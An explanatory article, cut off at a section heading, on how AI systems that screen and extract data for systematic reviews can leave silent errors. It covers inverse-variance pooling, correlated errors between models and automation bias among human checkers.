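# Silent errors in AI-automated systematic reviews and meta-analyses

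## How a systematic review is made and what AI now does in it

A systematic review gathers and appraises all the evidence on one question by a method fixed in advance. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Doctors, guideline panels and governments rely on reviews because nobody can read every trial of a common treatment, and someone who reads only the trials that come to hand will often end up with a biased set. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) also lists drug licensing and insurance coverage among the decisions that rest on reviews. It is a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, the field's standard manual. Cochrane, which publishes the Handbook, is an international organisation that produces reviews of health care.

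A traditional systematic review takes about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks, according to *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026). Software has automated parts of this work for more than a decade, and large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have recently automated much more of it. Some systems now go from a typed question to a finished report without a person in between. Crashes and nonsensical output are easy to notice, but other errors leave a review that looks finished and correct. A silent error changes a review's content without triggering any of the checks the review normally goes through.

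### From the question to the included trials

Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) outlines a systematic review in ten steps. In the first three, before searching for trials, the reviewers define the question, decide which studies will be eligible and plan their methods. A question about a treatment usually has four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). For example, it might ask whether, in adults with heart failure, a certain drug lowers the number of deaths compared with placebo. The reviewers write these decisions down in a protocol. The order matters because a reviewer who already knows which trials had favorable results could unintentionally write eligibility criteria to fit them. Cochrane recommends also registering the protocol in PROSPERO, a public register of reviews (Cumpston and Flemyng, *Planning a Cochrane Review*, 2024).

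Next, an information specialist turns the question into search strings for several databases. The search is meant to be as extensive as possible (Arber, Wood and Miller, 2024, *Search strategy development*), so it also returns many irrelevant records.

Screening means deciding which of those records meet the inclusion criteria. Booth's *Study Selection* describes the usual routine, in which at least two reviewers read the titles and abstracts independently, compare their decisions, and settle conflicts by discussion or with a third person. They then get the full text of the remaining records and repeat the process, noting a reason for each exclusion.

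Two measures describe how well a screener, human or program, does this. Suppose a search returns 2,000 records, of which 40 are relevant. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that the screener keeps, so keeping 38 of the 40 gives a sensitivity of 95%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the screener rejects, so rejecting 1,764 of the 1,960 gives a specificity of 90%. The 196 irrelevant records kept by mistake take some hours to read, but a reviewer will throw them out at the full-text stage. Rejecting the 2 relevant records is the more serious mistake, because nobody looks at them again. Accuracy, the share of all records classified correctly, counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a screener who rejected all 2,000 records would be 98% accurate without finding a single relevant one.

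The next step is data extraction, in which reviewers go through the study reports and copy out the numbers and study details needed for the analysis. One trial may have produced a conference abstract, a main paper and a long-term follow-up. Li, Higgins and Deeks, in *Collecting data*, therefore treat the study, not the report, as the unit of a review. Reviewers have to link each trial's reports, or they may count the same patients twice. Cochrane requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently, because these numbers go straight into the pooled result.

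The reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far its design and conduct could distort its result. They assume that the trial and its data are real and ask, for instance, whether patients were assigned to groups truly at random, whether patients and doctors knew who got which treatment, and how many patients dropped out.

### Pooling, with a worked example

A meta-analysis is at bottom a weighted average. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe two stages. The reviewer first expresses every trial's result in the same way, as an effect with a standard error (SE), which measures how much chance could have moved that effect. The reviewer then averages the effects and gives the more precise trials more weight. In the common inverse-variance method the formulas are:

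weight = 1 / SE²

pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

SE of the pooled effect = 1 / √(sum of weights)

Because the standard error enters as a square, a trial with half the standard error of another gets four times its weight.

The effect in the example below is a risk ratio, the risk of the outcome in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.80 means a risk one fifth lower. Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of such ratios, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, note. On that scale no effect is 0, and a halving and a doubling of risk lie equally far from it, at −0.69 and +0.69. Here are five invented trials of one drug, where the outcome is death:

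| Trial | Log risk ratio | SE | Weight | Weight × effect | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.20 | 25 | −7.50 | 0.74 (0.50 to 1.10) |
| B | −0.20 | 0.20 | 25 | −5.00 | 0.82 (0.55 to 1.21) |
| C | −0.10 | 0.25 | 16 | −1.60 | 0.90 (0.55 to 1.48) |
| D | −0.40 | 0.25 | 16 | −6.40 | 0.67 (0.41 to 1.09) |
| E | +0.05 | 0.20 | 25 | +1.25 | 1.05 (0.71 to 1.56) |
| Sum | | | 107 | −19.25 | |

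The pooled log risk ratio is −19.25 / 107 = −0.180, and its standard error is 1 / √107 = 0.097. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives −0.369 to +0.010. Converted back from logarithms, the pooled risk ratio is 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval (CI) from 0.69 to 1.01. This interval is much narrower than that of any single trial, which is the main reason for pooling.

If researchers repeated a study endlessly and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, provided that every assumption behind the calculation holds. The textbook appendix *Fundamental Statistics* lists as a common mistake the belief that the truth has a 95% chance of lying inside the one interval a study produced. The assumptions matter for automated reviews because the interval allows for chance but not for errors such as a missed trial or a miscopied number.

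By convention, a result is statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes the value for no effect, here 1. The same test can be expressed as a P value, the probability of a result at least this far from no effect if the drug did nothing. In the example P is about 0.06, just over the customary limit of 0.05. So the five trials show neither that the drug helps nor that it is useless, since the interval runs from a risk 31% lower to a risk 1% higher. Cochrane EPOC's *Results should not be reported as statistically significant or statistically non-significant* (2013) advises reviewers to drop the yes-or-no wording and report the estimate with its interval. Many readers still look first at whether the interval crosses 1, and in this example the upper limit is so close to 1 that a small mistake in one row could move it below 1.

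The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, which is usually taken to assume that all five trials estimate the same effect. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial. It adds an estimate of that variation to each trial's SE² before taking the inverse, which makes the weights more equal and usually widens the interval. In the example, the five results vary slightly less than expected from chance alone (Cochran's Q, the usual statistic, is 2.6 against an expected 4), so the simplest random-effects method, DerSimonian-Laird, sets the extra variation to zero and gives the same answer.

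### GRADE and the way to a guideline

Reviewers then rate how much confidence the pooled estimate deserves. The most widely used system for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, count over 100 organisations that have adopted it, among them the World Health Organization and NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England. GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower it, usually by one level at a time, for any of five reasons:

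- risk of bias in the trials
- inconsistency between their results
- indirectness, where the patients or treatments differ from those in the question
- imprecision
- publication bias

Evidence from non-randomised studies traditionally starts at low, and reviewers can raise it, for instance when the effect is very large.

Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with a review of compression stockings on long flights. Nine trials with 2,637 participants gave a risk ratio of 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) for blood clots without symptoms, and the certainty was rated high. For clots in superficial veins, the risk ratio was 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13), and the certainty was rated moderate because the interval included 1, which means no difference. The five-trial example would probably lose a level for the same reason. None of the five reasons for lowering a rating covers reviewers' mistakes, such as misreading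 a table.

The ratings go into a table that lists the effect, the number of trials and participants, and the certainty for each outcome. Guideline developers often work from a more detailed version, the evidence profile. The panel weighs benefits against harms and costs and decides how strongly to recommend the treatment. GRADE keeps this judgement separate from the certainty of the evidence, so a low-certainty finding can still lead to a strong recommendation, and a high-certainty finding to a weak one. A panel member who reads "risk ratio 0.84, five trials, moderate certainty" is relying on earlier steps in which a person or an AI system chose the five trials and copied ten numbers from their reports.

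### What AI does at each step

Ranking tools for screening are the older kind of automation and are still common. A reviewer labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, and a machine-learning program learns which words go with which label and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. The program re-ranks the list as the reviewer works down it and labels more records. After a long run of irrelevant records, the reviewer may decide to stop, leaving the rest unread. ASReview, Abstrackr and Rayyan offer versions of this.

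Cochrane has used machine learning in its own workflow for years. Its RCT Classifier, part of the service described in Cochrane's *Screen4Me*, scores each record by how likely it is to report a randomised trial. Cumpston and Flemyng write that Cochrane also uses machine learning and a crowd of volunteers to fill its central register of trials, so a human team searching that register already depends on a classifier's decisions.

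Language models need no labelled examples. With the screening prompt that Lin and Yeh print, the model receives the inclusion criteria, a title and an abstract, and has to answer "include", "exclude" or "uncertain", with a sentence or two of reasons and a level of confidence. For extraction, the model receives the full text of a paper and fills in a form with fields such as the number of patients per group, the effect estimate and the limits of its confidence interval. Language models also draft search strings, suggest risk-of-bias judgements and write the text of the review.

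The widest survey of these tools is *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026), a scoping review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. It covers 222 articles that evaluated AI for some step of a review, and identifies 65 tools as well as 25 open-source models and algorithms. Of the articles, 137 were about screening titles and abstracts, 58 about data extraction and 42 about searching. More than half were published in 2024, when studies of general-purpose language models increased steeply. OpenAI's GPT models, including ChatGPT, appeared in 70 articles.

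Harasgama found much less evidence on whether the tools help. Most articles reported technical scores such as sensitivity. Only nine measured time or workload, all using a statistic for the share of records a reviewer can skip without losing relevant studies. One of the 222 articles was a randomised trial, few tested a tool inside a real review, and none compared the older ranking tools with language models. The survey's database search ended in February 2025, so the language models in it are old by now. According to its abstract, two reviewers screened independently, but according to its methods section, one person screened the titles and abstracts and another screened the full texts, so some eligible articles may be missing. Harasgama thinks the survey probably underestimates actual use of the tools, because authors do not always disclose it.

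Lin and Yeh compared what six systems covered as of March 2026, going by the published documentation:

| System | Search | Titles and abstracts | Full texts | Extraction | Risk of bias | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covidence | – | AI | manual | AI, some fields | template | – |
| DistillerSR | – | AI | manual | AI | template | – |
| Nested Knowledge | AI | AI | manual | AI | template | AI |
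| TrialMind | AI | AI | AI | AI | – | – |
| otto-SR | – | AI | AI | AI | AI | R code |
| meta-pipe | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | R code |

A dash means that Lin and Yeh found no such feature. R is a programming language for statistics.

### How end-to-end systems are built

An end-to-end system takes a review from search or extraction to pooled results and a draft report. Such systems tend to use language models for the reading and judging and ordinary code for the statistics. The code will correctly average whatever numbers the models output, including wrong ones.

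meta-pipe, Lin and Yeh's own system, has ten stages and runs on two of Anthropic's Claude models, a larger one for difficult judgements and a smaller one for bulk classification. It stops at five points for a human decision: the scope of the question, disagreements in screening, the type of analysis, the GRADE ratings and the interpretation. In place of two independent screeners, the same model screens every record twice with a little randomness switched on, and the software measures how often the two passes agree beyond what chance would produce. Lin and Yeh are frank that this tests the stability of the model's decisions, and that it does not replace independent dual review. At the other end, the manuscript stage reads the effect estimates directly from the statistical output, so that the model has no chance to invent them. They estimate the cost at $15 to $30 for a review of five to ten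 studies.

Lin and Yeh report no validation data for meta-pipe, though they explain why a pipeline this long needs validation. If each of ten stages were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, only about 60% of reviews would be free of errors. They think the true figure is higher, because people catch some errors at the decision points and the statistical code doesn't introduce model errors, but nobody has yet measured it for meta-pipe.

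*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that can run from question to report with no human decisions. It splits the work among agents, language-model programs that each have one task. A planning agent writes the protocol, a search agent queries five open databases, and other agents fetch the papers, judge eligibility, map the experiments inside each paper and extract the statistics. To guard against invented figures, a validation agent looks for every extracted number in the source article and deletes those it cannot find. A separate filter chooses among the real figures, keeping one result per study and outcome. A complete run made about 200 calls to a small OpenAI model, took half an hour and cost around $1.50.

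Taherinezhad and colleagues tested AutoSynthesis on whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages from humans or other controls. They compared its result with a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, two of whom also worked on AutoSynthesis. AutoSynthesis retrieved 28 records and pooled 8 studies, 5 of which were among the 7 pooled in the 2025 meta-analysis. The effect measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. The 2025 meta-analysis found an effect of 0.020 (interval −0.048 to 0.093), and AutoSynthesis found 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226).

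Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the gap of 0.12 falls within the 0.20 tolerance used in earlier work on reanalyses. That is generous, since the two intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093, and only the automated review would lead a reader to conclude that an advantage for language models has been shown. Part of the gap may not be due to error, because one of the system's extra studies appeared after the experts had finished searching and another was a preprint from a site they had not searched. The lead author of the expert review judged a third extra study irrelevant to the review question. The system also missed two of the experts' studies, one because its search did not find it and one because the software could not obtain the PDF.

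Other groups are working on a far larger scale. *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) reports on the Virtual Biotech, a system that can run up to 37,000 agents on the published trial literature. Its developers described it in *Science* in September 2026, and it has already identified a candidate treatment for lung cancer.

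## What makes an error silent

An error in a review is silent if it changes what the review contains, the result still looks plausible, and none of the review's usual checks catches it. In most reviews, those checks are comparison of two people's screening decisions and extracted numbers, error messages and range limits in the software, and reading of the draft by co-authors and peer reviewers. Whether an error is silent therefore depends on which checks the review uses. For example, a misread sample size that a second extractor would catch is a silent error in a review with only one extractor.

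Suppose a trial enrolled 240 patients and followed 212 of them to the end, and the review needs the number followed up. If the software crashes on the PDF or leaves the cell empty, somebody will notice. If it enters 2,400, a range check will probably catch the error. If it enters 240, the analysis runs normally because the number is plausible, and anyone who searches the paper for it will find it. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, found this kind of mistake more often than invented information. When the model inserted wrong information, it had usually taken it from another part of the paper, such as the baseline sample in place of the follow-up sample. Its most common error was to enter "not specified" when the paper did contain the information. This is harder to notice than an empty cell because it looks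 like a finding about the paper.

Language models also invent references. Anyone who looks up an invented title finds nothing, so this error is silent only if nobody looks. The validation agent in AutoSynthesis looks up numbers in a similar way, so it would delete an invented figure but keep the 240.

Reported uncertainty differs from a silent error because readers can see that the evidence is weak, and the review may contain no error. Examples include a wide confidence interval, a GRADE rating of "very low" or a note that three papers could not be obtained.

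### Borderline cases

An error can be silent whether or not it changes the pooled result. In the five-trial example from the previous section, trials A and B have the same standard error and so the same weight. If an extractor enters each trial's result in the other's row, the pooled risk ratio stays at 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01). This is still a silent error, because the table of results is part of the review and two of its rows are now false. It will matter as soon as someone analyses a subgroup that includes A but not B, or copies one of the rows into another review. If the extractor types −0.20 instead of −0.10 for trial C, the pooled risk ratio becomes 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99), and an inconclusive result becomes statistically significant. The two errors are equally hard to see.

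Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, re-extracted the data of 201 published reviews and found at least one extraction error in 85.1% of them. They then separately studied how the errors affected the results. Whatever checks the reviews went through before publication had missed all of these errors.

A relevant study that no database holds, such as a trial that a company finished but never published, is harder to classify. Reviewers who search every database correctly have made no mistake, but their pooled estimate may be wrong. If they warn that unpublished trials may exist and lower the certainty rating, they have reported an uncertainty. If they present the estimate as a summary of all the evidence, that claim is a silent error, and comparing the review with its sources will never reveal it.

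Finally, some items, such as whether follow-up was "adequate", have no answer that everyone would accept. Two careful reviewers may disagree, and until the protocol sets a rule, it makes little sense to call either of them wrong.

### How many errors get through

The number of silent errors depends on two factors:

silent error rate = error rate × share of errors that the checks miss

Suppose one system gets 5% of values wrong and reviewers catch four out of five of its errors, leaving 1% of values silently wrong. Another system gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch one error in five, leaving 1.6% silently wrong. The second system is more accurate but leaves more silent errors. Most of the evaluations in Harasgama's survey report technical scores such as sensitivity, which reflect the system's errors but not how many of them reviewers catch.

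The second factor can be large even when people do all the work. In the randomised trial *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 100 postgraduate students extracted data from drug trials and from trials of other treatments, followed by a round of double-checking. The preprint, *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), reports that the share of drug trials with errors fell from 64.65% to 44.88% after the check, and the share of other trials with errors fell from 59.90% to 39.54%. About two thirds of the faulty extractions were therefore still faulty. Experienced reviewers might well do better than students.

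Automatic range and consistency checks detect impossible or contradictory values, but most wrong values are neither. Lin and Yeh list three known failures of meta-pipe's extraction: it reads the wrong table, mistakes another outcome for the primary one, and confuses intention-to-treat results with per-protocol results. Intention-to-treat results count all patients in the groups they were assigned to, while per-protocol results count only those who followed the treatment plan. A paper may report both results, and both will be of a reasonable size. Peer reviewers who read only the manuscript cannot tell which one the model took. The main remaining protection is to have another person or model read the source, which helps only if the second reader does not make the same mistake.

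### Two checkers and the same mistake

Suppose two checkers each get a share e of the items wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share e² of the items. Usually they are not independent, because a confusing table tends to confuse everyone. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 if one checker's errors tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if both err on exactly the same items. Then:

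share of items on which both err = e² + r·e(1 − e)

The second term is the covariance of the two checkers' errors, which equals their correlation, r, times the variance of a single checker's errors, e(1 − e). If the checkers have different error rates e₁ and e₂, the expression becomes e₁e₂ + r·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂)).

A shared error stays hidden only if both checkers give the same wrong answer. If one enters 240 and the other 221, the comparison flags the item even though both are wrong. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that checkers who are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time. Each checker has an error rate of 5%.

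| Correlation r | Both err | Share of one checker's errors that the other also gets wrong | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 0.15% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 29% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 76% | 2.3% |

With r = 0.5, double errors are ten times as common as with independent checkers, and improving the checkers helps less. Halving the error rate from 5% to 2.5% cuts double errors to a quarter if errors are independent, but only to half, or 1.3%, if r = 0.5.

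When two reviewers are both wrong, the error is harder to detect in screening than in extraction. A record is either relevant or not, so two screeners who both misjudge it always agree, and a relevant study that they both reject is lost without a flag.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Since a comparison flags all the other pairs, this is the share of faulty items that a comparison misses. For the table's figures, it is about 1.5% at r = 0 and 21% at r = 0.5.

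*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which suggests that better models will not necessarily be more independent.

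In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Data extraction allows many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test, but a paper contains only a few numbers that could pass for the right one, so two models that go wrong will often choose the same number.

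### Agreement between models and agreement with the truth

Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, tested whether agreement between models is a good sign that extracted data are correct. They had four models (Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) extract 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four received the same prompt and the same text version of each paper. The answers taken as correct came from an earlier review by three people, and two researchers coded every item again from the PDFs, with a third to settle differences.

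The researchers scored the answers twice, once for an exact match and once for the same meaning, and the scores differed greatly. On one item, the main performance measure, every model scored 0% for exact matches although about 90% of its answers were right in substance. The table leaves out eight items that all four models marked "not reported" and 433 items on which no single answer had the most votes.

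| Agreement among the four models | Items | Exactly right | Right in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three agree | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two agree, the others each differ | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

Unanimity is evidence that an answer is correct, but 43 of the 910 unanimous answers were wrong in meaning, about one for every two papers. A workflow that doesn't review unanimous answers would accept all 43. The reference standard may itself be wrong on a few of these.

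Each of the four models was wrong in meaning on about 18% of the 1,994 items. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong together on about 2 items, but they were unanimously wrong on 43. Sanlier and colleagues base their own argument for shared errors on kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.376 among the models and fell to 0.304 when the reference standard was added as a fifth rater. This drop is weaker evidence than the number of unanimous errors, because part of it came from labels that were written differently in the reference standard.

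The kind of item mattered as much as the number of votes. When scored by exact match, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time for simple items, 73.2% for items of medium complexity and 38.1% for complex questions about methods. The last figure is based on only 21 items, because the models rarely all agreed on complex ones, and it might be higher if answers were scored by meaning.

In an earlier experiment, *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* used GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract 23 items from reports of prostate cancer trials. In the 17 reports kept back for testing, each model alone was right about 90% of the time. The models agreed on 342 of 391 answers, and 94% of those were correct. Where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. Agreement raised accuracy but still left about 20 wrong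 answers. The 6% error rate among agreed answers is close to the 4.7% in the imaging papers, where the models were almost two years newer, but the tasks differed too much to infer a trend.

The researchers then showed each model the other's answer on the 49 disputed items and asked it to check again. The models came to agree on 25 of them, with an accuracy of 76%. The researchers presented this as a gain, and it does improve overall accuracy. But about 6 of the 25 new agreements were wrong, and a person comparing the two models' answers would no longer see a conflict on those items.

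*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) cross-tabulates the results of two models on 384 fields from eight papers on repeat knee ligament surgery, so r, the correlation between the models' errors, can be calculated directly. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on 21. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on one or two fields, but both were wrong on 15. This gives an r of about 0.63, or 0.75 if partly correct answers also count as errors. The table does not separate identical wrong answers from different ones, so the number of hidden errors could be as high as 15.

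Vivekanantha and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that the models make up for each other's mistakes, since at least one was fully correct in 95.1% of fields. Their table adds up to 339 of 384 fields, or 88.3%. Even the correct figure is little evidence about hidden errors unless a person can tell which model is right, and where both give the same wrong answer, nothing prompts that person to look. One unblinded reviewer graded all the answers, and eight papers on one operation are a small basis for estimating r. Still, a correlation of 0.6 or more between models from competing companies is far from independence.

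Models with different training can still make correlated errors. They will miss the same things if they read the same faulty text conversion of a PDF or never see the supplement. Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, had eight models extract 186 variables from 2,179 psychology studies. Accuracy varied most between variables and least between models. If difficulty depends mainly on the variable, a second model will tend to be less accurate on the same variables as the first.

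### Confidence scores

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. A wrong value with a high score still goes into the analysis without human review. Lin and Yeh say that meta-pipe's scores come from the language model, are uncalibrated, and serve to sort items for review.

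*Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2026), a conference abstract from November, shows that silent errors can remain even when such a policy works well. The system accepted 116 of 272 fields without review, sent 154 to a person and rejected 2. The accepted values were 95.7% accurate and overall accuracy was 98.2%. Both figures work out to 5 errors, so every remaining error was among the values that nobody checked. The result also implies that people corrected all the other fields perfectly, which the double-checking trial gives little reason to expect.

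Meta-pipe has a related weakness because it screens twice with the same model. It requires a kappa of at least 0.60 between the two passes, but a model that misapplies a criterion the same way both times will easily meet that threshold. In the formula, r is then close to 1, and the second pass catches almost none of the first pass's errors.

### People who check AI output

The usual safeguard against these errors is to have a person check the AI's work. But a person who sees the AI's answer first is not an independent checker, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

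The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. These percentages do not carry over to systematic reviews, because the AI was simulated and rating a mammogram takes more judgement than finding a number in a table, but wrong suggestions probably make reviewers less accurate too.

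Evidence from real reviews is somewhat reassuring. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared extraction by Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people, using 9,341 data items from six ongoing reviews. The AI-assisted method got 9.0% of items wrong, against 11.0% for people alone, and the rates of major errors were 2.5% and 2.7%. If the verifiers deferred too much to Claude, the final data were still no worse than those from the usual human-only method. More sceptical verifiers might have caught a good part of the 9.0%.

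Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, collects findings from other fields that complicate the standard advice to reviewers. In one experiment, people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on the algorithm, yet reviewers are often told to take responsibility for whatever the AI produces. Detailed explanations from a system increase trust in it and can lead people to rely on it too much. Macnamara also describes complacency, in which users stop evaluating how well a system performs, and a related illusion, in which reviewers believe they have considered everything about a study when the model has processed only the main PDF. A careful human extractor would also open the supplement, the registration and perhaps an earlier version of the paper. Someone who checks the model's output against only the main PDF will find it correct and miss what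 the PDF leaves out.

### Assistant, second coder or judge

How an error can go unnoticed depends on the AI's role in data extraction. Jansen and colleagues proposed comparing three roles, and Macnamara discusses how each might affect the people involved. As an assistant, the AI finds or extracts information and a person decides. As a second coder, it extracts the data independently of a person, and someone then compares the two versions. As a judge, it decides which of several answers is right.

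An AI assistant's error survives if the person accepts it, so automation bias is the main worry. Macnamara expects people to defer less to an "assistant" than to a "judge" or an "independent coder", because "assistant" implies lower rank. Macnamara proposes to test this guess by randomly assigning skilled researchers to work without AI or with AI in one of the three roles.

A second coder is safer in principle, because the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen et al.) recommends replacing the second human extractor with AI and having another person reconcile the differences. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (Motzfeldt Jensen, Brix Danielsen et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion after finding 92.4% agreement with human reviewers and an error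 rate of 5.2% for the model. These figures don't settle whether AI is a good second coder, because that depends on how often the model and the person make the same mistake. A model with a higher error rate could be the better second coder if its mistakes differ from the person's.

Reviewers can also lose this independence without noticing. They often revise a prompt until the output looks right, which Macnamara points out may train the model to agree with them. If it does, the comparison will show high agreement because r has gone up.

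Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to judge other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the judge. Lin and Yeh note that the evaluation of otto-SR, a competing system, relied on a language model as judge. A judge that only settles disputes between coders is never given the items on which they agree and are both wrong.

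In practice, the same model can both help produce a review and check it. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a 2026 meta-analysis, used Claude Opus 4.8 to rank records for screening, verify screening and extraction decisions against the sources, compute the pooled results and help draft the text. The author made all final decisions and checked them against the original papers.

### Disagreement as a signal

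Disagreement between checkers is often more informative than agreement. Sanlier and colleagues found 345 items on which four models gave four different answers. At least one answer was right in meaning for 96.2% of these items, so a person reviewing one has a good chance of finding the correct answer among the four. Disagreement also exposes human mistakes. Sercombe and colleagues found 14 fields in one review and 4 in another where the model was right and the human extractor was wrong.

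Jansen and colleagues suggest calling in a second human coder only when the first disagrees with most of the models. This saves much work, but the second coder never sees the errors that the first shares with most of the models. Macnamara adds that a coder who is called in only occasionally has read less of the literature and is less likely to recognise its quirks, such as a sample size that changes between sections of a paper.

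Disagreement can also reveal a badly worded question. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five language models apply a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already rated. One question asked whether group sizes were reported for all the statistical models tested. The language models tended to answer yes if they found group sizes for some of them, while the experts required group sizes for all. The researchers split this question in two, clarified others and removed four. Kappa between each model and the experts rose from a range of 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73. Some of that gain must come from dropping difficult questions, and the researchers had to map the old expert ratings onto the new checklist.

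One of the removed questions asked whether a paper plotted the estimated trajectories for each statistical model tested. The language models often answered yes when they found a single plot, and on average their answers matched the experts' only about 10% of the time. Because the question allows only yes or no, the five language models must mostly have agreed, so comparing their answers would have flagged few of these errors.

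## Whether automated reviews make fewer errors than human ones

The argument for handing reviews over to AI goes roughly as follows:

1. Human reviewers make many errors.
2. AI systems make fewer errors on the same tasks.
3. Replacing people with AI systems would therefore leave fewer errors in reviews.

There is good evidence that people often make errors in reviews, though some of the best-known figures measure something narrower than they seem to. The evidence that AI systems make fewer errors comes mainly from one large study of a system called otto-SR, and it depends heavily on how well the people in that study performed. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion also depends on assumptions about which errors remain and who is left to catch them.

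### How often people err in screening

A single screener misses about 13% of relevant studies and a pair misses about 3%, according to a randomised trial that Gartlehner and colleagues ran on Cochrane Crowd, a website where volunteers help to sort research. After a training exercise, 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews, one on a drug topic and one on public health. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* summarises the trial and gives a sensitivity of 86.6% for one screener (interval 80.6 to 91.2) and 97.5% for two (95.1 to 98.8).

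Adding a second screener reduced missed studies by nearly as much as one could hope. If each person misses 13.4% of relevant studies, and a study is lost only when both reject it, two people whose errors are fully independent would lose 1.8%. The trial's figure was 2.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between their errors. However, these screeners were strangers working separately, and two colleagues who wrote the criteria together may miss more of the same studies.

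Individual reviewers also vary widely around these averages. Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019), in BMC Medical Research Methodology, collected 23 single screenings by nine reviewers. The median share of missed studies was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience, and the highest share in any screening was 58%. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* compiles benchmarks in which individual reviewers found between 47% and 90% of eligible studies, while pairs missed at most about 1%. So the 13% figure probably describes a novice working alone better than it describes a professional team.

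It is less clear how often these losses would change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites two earlier studies of this question. One found no change, while the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

### How often people err in extraction

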